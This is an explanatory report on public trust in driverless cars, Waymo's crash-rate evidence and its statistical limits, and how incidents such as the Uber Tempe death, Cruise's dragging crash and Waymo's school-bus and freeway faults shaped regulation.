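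Trust explains only part of the gap in acceptance. In both countries, the part that trust does not explain is slightly larger than the part it does. Liu and colleagues treat the unexplained part as not statistically significant, but their samples were too small to show that it is zero. The students also answered all the questions in one sitting, so the analysis cannot show whether low trust made them reject the risk. Trust and acceptance of risk are closely related ideas to begin with, since Liu and colleagues themselves describe trust in a technology as, in essence, a willingness to accept some risk.

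The students may also have trusted the self-driving car less because they did not believe it was as safe as the average driver, as they had been told. A claim about a new machine deserves more doubt than one about taxi drivers, and a student who suspected that the real figure was worse would have had good reason to be less accepting. The later survey about a taxi five times as safe fits this explanation. Respondents trusted that taxi almost as much as the human driver (6.02 and 6.12) but feared it much more (5.36 and 3.51). A better safety figure seems to restore trust without removing fear, which would help to explain why good statistics do not persuade everyone to ride.

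### Smoke alarms, airbags and vaccines

Betrayal aversion is the special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in 2003, in which people judged how much a company should pay as punishment for a fire its product had caused. They awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when the product was a smoke alarm than when it was a refrigerator.

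In the other experiment, people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working, and the second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants were willing to take the first, although the second had about half the total risk, assuming that failing to work is as bad as causing harm.

Overweighting small probabilities is not enough to produce that choice. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, with the same value for losses as before, gives a 2% risk a weight of 0.062. Risks of 1% and 0.01%, weighed separately, get weights of 0.040 and 0.002, which add up to about 0.041 before rounding. Someone with these weights who prefers the first vaccine must think harm from a vaccine about 13 times as bad as the same harm from the disease.

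Omission bias could explain part of that factor, since the second vaccine causes harm directly, while the first fails to prevent it. The comparison between the smoke alarm and the refrigerator isolates the effect of betrayal better because both cause a fire.

The experiment closest to driving concerned airbags. *Safety First?*, a 2011 paper by Koehler and Gershoff, reported five studies, which had 120 to 246 participants each, according to Time. In one study, participants chose between two cars. In the first car, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. The second car's airbag was more likely to save a life but had a tiny chance of killing the driver. ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* reports that most participants avoided the safer car.

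The effect weakened when Koehler and Gershoff reduced the emotion. More people took the safer option when the protective product harmed by omission instead of by action, when they saw positive images or a picture of the risks, and when they were choosing for someone else. This suggests that people react to the thought of betrayal and give less weight to the odds.

Koehler and Gershoff defended the aversion in a 2005 commentary, *Betrayal Aversion Is Reasonable*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The aversion may be reasonable because people rely on protective products. A family that owns a smoke alarm may take less care in other ways, so an alarm that starts a fire does more damage than the fire alone. Harsh penalties also give makers of safety devices a reason to test them well.

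Shariff and colleagues apply this to how companies and officials have promoted automated cars. Some have promised to cut road deaths by 90% or even 94%. The 94% figure comes from counting the fatal crashes in which human error was the immediate cause and assuming that software would prevent all of them and cause none of its own. A fatal crash in a car sold as a safety device resembles a fire started by a smoke alarm, whereas a fatal crash in the same car sold as a chance to read on the way to work would be closer to a fire started by a refrigerator.

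By this argument, each promise of safety makes each later crash worse for the company. Shariff and colleagues add that the promise may not attract many customers anyway, because the risk is already low. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a traffic accident was 1 in 572 in 2017. A car that halved the risk would reduce it to 1 in 1,144, which most people would notice less than an easier commute. Shariff and colleagues suggest that companies talk more about convenience.

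The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. An experiment would have to describe the same crash to two groups, only one of which had first read the company's promise, and compare their reactions. Staying silent could also fail, because the public would still ask whether the cars were safe, and a company that avoided the question might seem to be hiding something.

Economists use the term "betrayal aversion" in another sense. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in six countries were less willing to take a risk when another person, rather than chance, decided the outcome. This could make passengers more willing to accept risk from a machine than from a taxi driver, because software cannot choose to drive recklessly. But that depends on whether passengers see the software as something like chance or as the product of a company's choices about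 them.

### Who gets the blame

If people were simply biased against machines, they would blame a machine more than a person for the same crash. Awad and Levine (2020) tested this with stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the first, and each could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

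In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), when only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person or a machine. An early version of the paper gave average ratings for these cases of 53 for a human and 50 for a machine. When a human and a machine both erred, participants blamed the human more, and they blamed the machine much less than when it erred alone.

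| Car in which every driver erred | Blame on the machine (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Machine drives alone | 75.6 |
| Machine drives, human on standby | 59.5 |
| Human drives, machine on standby | 48.5 |

People in Awad and colleagues' study rated human and machine drivers as similarly competent, so lower expectations do not explain why participants excused the machine.

The extra blame on the human varied a lot between studies. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 in the fourth. In the third, where the choice was between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, it was under 4 points. In the fifth, which was by far the largest with 2,000 participants, it was under 3. People may therefore blame drivers only slightly more than their cars, but none of these studies found that they blame the cars more.

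According to ioplus' *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that people put most of the blame for a crash on the driver of a partly automated car, even when the driver had no reasonable chance of preventing it.

These findings mostly concern supervised systems. Awad and Levine worry that the public will react too weakly to faulty software in such cars and that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. They suggest that federal law may have to set the standards. For a driverless car, the comparable figure is the 75.6 for a machine driving alone. The same crash could therefore damage a robotaxi company's reputation more than that of a company selling driver assistance, even if no one holds machines to a stricter standard.

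Participants in a newer set of experiments placed some extra blame on machines. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave British participants nine short stories in which a vehicle met an obstacle or emergency, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an ambulance stuck behind it. The driver was either an autonomous system or a professional, and the instructions described both as having "an impeccable safety record". In the first experiment (129 people), the vehicle crossed a broken white line, which British law allows when it is safe. It illegally crossed solid double lines in the second (152 people) and stayed in its lane in the third (171 people).

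When the manoeuvre was legal, participants blamed the machine more than the human only in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect a computer to react faster than a person in an emergency but to be worse at reading ordinary traffic. When the manoeuvre was illegal, participants blamed the machine more whether or not there was an emergency, by 4.5 to 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. They also blamed the machine more when the vehicle obeyed the law and stayed in its lane, although the researchers had expected them to blame it less because people think of machines as followers of rules.

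Who was driving made only a small difference, and luck mattered far more. In the second experiment, average blame was 5.5 when the manoeuvre ended in a collision and 2.9 when it ended in a near miss, although the driver could not control which happened. People who judge by results will judge any fleet harshly after a crash, even if the car's decision was sensible.

The differences in trust were much larger. After each story, participants said how far they would trust that driver or system in future, and in the first two experiments they rated the human more than two points higher. Their trust in a human driver depended closely on how much they blamed that driver. Their trust in the machine depended less on blame and was strongly related to how they had felt about automated cars before reading the stories.

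Zhang and colleagues think that people judge a human driver as an individual but treat one automated car's behavior as typical of all automated cars. This generalization is reasonable for cars that share the same software. It could also explain why people demand a better safety record from machines even when they do not blame a machine much more than a person for a particular crash.

The same experiments give a little evidence against the idea that any error destroys confidence in a machine. After reading nine stories about automated cars making legal manoeuvres, participants trusted such cars more if the stories ended in near misses, and not detectably less if they ended in collisions. Participants became less likely to say they would use an automated car only when the stories described collisions after illegal manoeuvres or after the car had stayed in its lane. The researchers did not measure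 general trust in human drivers before and after the stories, so they could not test whether people forgive humans more easily.

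## How safe are driverless cars now, and how firmly is that known?

Waymo's driverless cars have roughly 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets in the same areas. This finding is fairly firm because researchers have reached similar results by several methods. Nobody can yet show that the cars kill fewer people, because deaths are so rare per mile. Other operators publish too little for anyone to calculate a comparable crash rate.

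### Which crashes count

The 68% figure that Jonathan Adkins welcomed came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, but the two groups have different reporting rules. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report the crashes of their automated vehicles. Until June 2025 it covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Private drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

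The researchers therefore cut the companies' reports down to the crashes that the police would probably have heard about.

| Stage of screening, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
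| Of those, crashes of Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

To narrow the 736 crashes to 159, Teoh and colleagues read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars look less safe.

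Waymo's cars had those 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

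The result depends heavily on the screening. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes among the 736, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human one. If they had dropped the doubtful cases, it would have been 0.5. But a few misjudged descriptions could not have produced the gap, because to match the human rate the researchers would have had to judge about 200 of the 372 crashes reportable, three times as many as they did. The reports also mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers called reportable and in 16% of the others.

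The gap varied a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

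The Austin result rests on only two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is only modestly higher than in Phoenix, while the human rate is about half the human rate in Phoenix. Some of the difference between the human rates may come from how crashes are recorded. Arizona's threshold for a police report was $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California, so the Phoenix data probably include more minor human crashes. The human data for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

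Waymo had 64 crashes, 67% fewer than the roughly 192 that human drivers would have had with the same mileage in each city. The mix of cities therefore does not explain the difference.

### Waymo's own count and the insurance claims

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported the new figures in September. Waymo gives the reductions, and the number of crashes can be estimated from them.

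| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The last row is the least certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and it marks a case "unknown" when it cannot get the report in time. The count of three could therefore rise to four or five, though the difference would still be large.

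Waymo also worked with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, to compare liability claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers did. Claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, because a person with a dented car has a reason to file a claim even if nobody called the police.

The three comparisons share some of their data.

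| Comparison | Crashes or claims of driverless cars | Driverless miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Company reports to NHTSA, which IIHS screened | Waymo | State police records and federal mileage estimates |
| Waymo | Waymo's reports to NHTSA, which Waymo classified | Waymo | State police records and public mileage data, which Waymo adjusted |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | Liability claims against Waymo | Waymo | Insurance claims data |

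All three studies depend on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove. An error in that number would affect every result, but Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study would match the human rate only if its cars had driven 16 million miles rather than 50 million.

According to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade body, still wants credible data on the frequency, cost and causes of claims before its members price automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers have to predict the cost of a claim as well as its likelihood, and even a light collision can be expensive when the car is covered in sensors.

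### What kind of human driving to compare with

IIHS and Waymo estimate similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but from very different rates. IIHS compares 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for driverless cars with 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo compares 0.67 with 3.77. Waymo's rates are higher because it counts every alleged injury, including those IIHS thought too slight for a police report, and also adjusts the human rate upward.

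Waymo raises the human rate partly to correct for underreporting, assuming that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, its benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that reporting may differ between cities. The injury figure already includes this correction, but the other two rows of Waymo's table do not. For those two rows, human underreporting supports Carscoops's suggestion that the cars are probably even safer than the figures show.

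Location matters at least as much. In San Francisco, the human rate of injury crashes is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 on Waymo's page. Underreporting accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's cars do 76% better than human drivers by the IIHS method and 90% better by Waymo's. Weighting by district is better in principle, but it makes the estimated advantage in San Francisco depend on a model of where crashes happen.

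**Roads.** Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study, and the company says it has too few freeway miles to analyse separately. We therefore cannot tell from this record whether the cars are safer than people on the freeways from which California barred them in November 2026. The driving also differs on ordinary streets. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, though the limit was missing for a quarter of the human ones. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow.

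Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but neither IIHS nor Waymo could adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages. This may make Waymo look less safe than it is. About 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, possibly because robotaxis do more of their driving in the evening. Nobody has published the hourly mileage needed to check this.

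Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, with better brakes and safety equipment, so some of the advantage could come from the cars rather than the software. To test this, the insurance study compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction in claims fell only from 88% to 86% for property damage and from 92% to 90% for bodily injury.

Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, and having nobody inside to hurt lowers the injury rate without any better driving. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is carrying anyone. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference. Empty miles also add traffic, but at Waymo's injury rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles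 for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes rose.

### Who caused the crashes

IIHS and Waymo both count every crash that involves a Waymo, whoever was to blame. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* draws on Waymo's descriptions of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, and in 24 more, another road user hit it from a different direction. The descriptions give only Waymo's account of each crash.

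A car that brakes without reason can cause the driver behind to hit it, so the software could be at fault even when a large share of the car's crashes are rear-end crashes. Crash rates per mile are more informative than these shares. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

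Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police records do the same for human-driven cars. This probably favours Waymo. Understanding AI found that Waymos' mistakes were usually stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A car that stops badly can make two other vehicles collide without touching either, as one Waymo seems to have done on a freeway. The rule also leaves out some human errors, but it leaves out more of the errors that Waymos typically make.

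Teoh and colleagues warn that a fleet with a lower crash rate than the average human driver is not necessarily safe. Waymo's comparison with an always attentive driver cannot yet be turned into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The crash record is therefore far more useful for comparing driverless cars with current human driving than for comparing them with people who think they drive better than average.

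### Why deaths are hardest to settle

None of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study was fatal. Human drivers on comparable streets were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have a one in three chance of having none.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Let F be the probability of a death per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than F, this chance must be no more than 5%. Because F is tiny, solving for n gives almost exactly:

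n = −ln(0.05) / F

The American rate for 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 0.0000000109) to show with 95 percent confidence that their rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

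Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, but the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car. In January 2025, a speeding SUV caused a pile-up that included an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's tally, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos up to August 2026 and notes that their causes remain unproven.

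Excluding the deaths that other drivers caused would not fix the calculation, because human drivers are also involved in fatal crashes they did not cause, and a fair comparison would have to exclude those from the human rate too. If all the deaths are included, 1.09 is the wrong human rate to use, because it counts each death once and divides by everyone's miles. When two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death, but both cars have been in a fatal crash. A count of every fatal crash involving a Waymo should be compared with a human rate that counts vehicles in fatal crashes, such as the 2.2 from the IIHS data.

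Kalra and Paddock also give a general formula that allows for deaths. A close approximation to it shows how the required distance grows.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to beat 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

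If the tally of three fatal crashes is right, Waymo had not driven far enough by the summer of 2026 to show, under either rate, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate of 2.2, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a roughly 9 to 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes, depending on how many miles Waymo added in July and August. That is mildly encouraging but well short of proof. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

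Measuring the size of an improvement takes many more miles. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, though a much safer fleet would need far fewer. The human death rate also changes. At the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, the required 275 million miles would rise to 294 million. The software changes even faster, and Waymo's total combines every version it has run without a driver, so the current version has a much shorter record.

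For now, the best evidence on deaths from driverless cars is indirect. The cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which suggests that deaths should fall too, since serious injuries and deaths tend to come from the same kinds of crash. Waymo also ran simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of past human crashes cannot include a fatal mistake that only software would make.

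### Other operators and supervised systems

Crash rates cannot be calculated from crash reports without the number of miles driven. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. IIHS judged 50 crashes of Cruise cars reportable, 41 of them driverless, along with 10 crashes of Zoox cars and 10 of cars from other companies. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Its cars seem to have been at fault in a slightly larger share of their driverless crashes than Waymo's (22% against 16%), but that does not show that they crashed more per mile.

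Tesla's crash reports are harder to use than most. Understanding AI found that the company redacts almost everything important, including what happened. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. In that later period, Zoox reported five and May Mobility two, some of them with a safety driver on board.

China's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had covered more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes. Waymo's results cannot show how safe other fleets are, because those fleets run different software, often with different sensors, in different places.

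The American reporting system has improved in one respect. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), NHTSA's order changed after 16 June 2025 to use damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This spares researchers many trivial cases, but raw counts from before and after that date are not comparable. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles every month by place and by whether a human was supervising. They say that reading every crash description by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

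Far more cars have supervised systems than driverless software, but less is known about how supervised systems affect crashes. NHTSA's order requires reports of crashes involving these systems, but not of the miles driven with them on. IIHS warns that many drivers trust these systems too much.

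## How have single crashes changed where driverless cars may operate?

Since 2018, officials and companies have several times taken driverless cars off some or all roads after a single incident. The severity of the harm mattered less to these decisions than whether officials believed the company had been open with them, and whether a fault had come back after the company tried to fix it. Cruise lost its California permits after one injury, and Waymo lost access to the state's freeways after incidents that injured nobody, while some deaths have led to no restriction.

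### From an accident to a signal

Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink the public effect of an event. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause great alarm and expense. They borrowed it from communications theory, in which each relay between a sender and a receiver can strengthen a signal, weaken it, or add and drop parts of it. Here the relays are scientists, journalists, campaigners, government agencies, and a person's friends and colleagues. Each passes on only part of the information, interprets it and attaches values to it.

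Kasperson and colleagues expect alarm to grow with the amount of coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic detail and loaded words. Even balanced coverage can raise alarm, because people are easier to frighten than to reassure.

An event can do more damage as a warning of worse to come than through the harm itself, as Three Mile Island showed. Its effect as a warning is called its signal value. A train crash has little signal value because people think they understand trains, so it may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends. Kasperson and colleagues give several examples of strong signals, including a regulator's statement that a contaminant is much less dangerous than other things. People may take such a statement to mean that the managers don't care who gets hurt. Waymo runs the same risk when it answers complaints with its crash statistics,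 as Potter says it has done in earlier disputes.

A crash can affect many people besides its victims through lost sales, higher insurance premiums, stricter rules and distrust of other technologies. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25%. The response to an accident can also increase physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of running a reactor. Barring robotaxis from freeways could also increase danger if they take longer routes on city streets, or if passengers go back to driving themselves.

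The framework describes events better than it predicts them. A strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation, so almost any outcome fits. Kasperson and colleagues also reject the idea of a "true" risk that society distorts, which makes it hard to say when a response is too large.

*Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, found that media coverage and public perceptions did much to shape the events' social and economic effects, and that the influence of both varied systematically with the kind of hazard. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a subject and had them pass messages about it from person to person. The messages contained more negative statements as they passed along the chain, especially when the subject was one that people dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct this.

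### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Three days later, police released video from the car that showed the employee looking down shortly before the impact, and news outlets around the world carried it. Uber had already stopped its tests in every city. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests in his state on 26 March, and in May Uber closed its Arizona operation for good.

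The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee had been looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety planning and its supervision of test drivers.

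A death is reason enough to suspend a test programme, and the video probably sped up the decision. Ducey acted 20 months before the board explained how poorly Uber had prepared, so the company's conduct cannot have influenced him as much as it would have later. The board's findings support his decision.

The restriction did not spread to other companies. The Tempe crash mostly damaged Uber, unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged the whole nuclear industry. California's first rules for testing and operating cars without a driver took effect on 2 April, two weeks after Herzberg's death. That October the state gave Waymo its first permit to test without anyone at the wheel. Coren (2018) noted in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* that 60 other manufacturers could still test there with safety drivers. In Arizona itself, Waymo opened a paid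 service near Phoenix in December.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first account to journalists left out the dragging. According to the California DMV, the video Cruise showed its officials the next day ended when the car first stopped, and they learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find that anyone had intended to deceive, but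 it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country. It then recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

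Cruise never carried paying passengers without a driver again. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The suspension had delayed Cruise by more than a year by then, so the crash probably contributed, but General Motors ended the service for commercial reasons.

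The timing suggests that Cruise's conduct mattered more to regulators than the harm. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the crash, although the DMV knew that someone had been badly injured. It lost them only after officials had seen the whole video and decided that the company had misled them. Conduct and harm are hard to separate, though, because the missing footage also showed the worst of the harm and the most alarming fault, which was that the car could not tell there was a person beneath it.

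Cruise had also received months of bad publicity. In August the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. But Waymo's cars stayed on the same streets throughout, and in March 2024 California allowed Waymo to expand. If the state had demanded zero risk from driverless cars, it would have stopped both companies.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a bystander's video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations by Waymos during the 2025 school year.

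Waymo said it had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. In a software recall, the company formally reports a defect to NHTSA and updates the cars, usually without bringing them to a garage. The Austin district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined.

The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had solved the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the incidents that prompted it happened after the update. In one, a Waymo stopped behind a bus in Austin, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past with the stop arms still out. If remote staff sometimes give the wrong answer, better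 driving software alone will not prevent all such violations.

Waymo reported no injuries when it announced the recall. The first investigation began because a rule was broken, and the second because a repair seemed not to have worked. Publicity helped start the process, since the Atlanta video came first, but neither investigation has changed where the cars may drive.

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. From a one-day count by bus drivers, an association of state school transport directors estimated about 39 million illegal passings in the 2024–25 school year, or about 12 per million miles across roughly 3.3 trillion miles of American driving. Waymo's 19 violations in Austin would match that rate if its cars had driven 1.6 million miles there, and would be a lower rate if they had driven more. The comparison is rough, because robotaxis may meet school buses more or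 less often than other cars do.

An Austin school police official instead compared repeat offenses. He said that 98% of drivers ticketed once for passing a bus did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept offending after its updates. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one way, because most drivers seldom meet a stopped school bus, while a fleet that counts as one driver meets them every school day. But it also shows whether a known fault persists, which a crash rate does not. Waymo can correct every car at once, so people reasonably expect a known fault to disappear faster than it would among millions of separate drivers.

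### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and stopped them twice in the following year.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymos drive into active construction zones |
| By 22 May | Waymo pauses freeway rides in several cities |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars |
| By 29 July | Freeway rides begin again |
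| 5 November | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass police officers who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public |
| By 28 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars |

Waymo announced the May pause itself. SFist (2026) reported that it came a day after the company had suspended all service in Atlanta, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of extreme weather and cars that had driven into floodwater. The June recall came after cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The software could not reliably recognise construction zones and ramp closures, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of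 robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) adds that every recalled car had the fault. By late July, freeway rides were returning (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

The November closure therefore repeated a fault that Waymo had already tried to correct. The DMV gave KQED this reason and also cited the encounter with the police.

The California DMV's order banning Waymo from freeways covers both its permit to carry passengers and its permit to test without a driver, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel, and its rides on ordinary streets continue. Waymo says its voluntary pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is to evaluate its performance.

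As of 28 November, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways and the company had no final fix. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the new recall came after cars entered closed lanes 11 times. The DMV has set no date for lifting its restriction. It will do so when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

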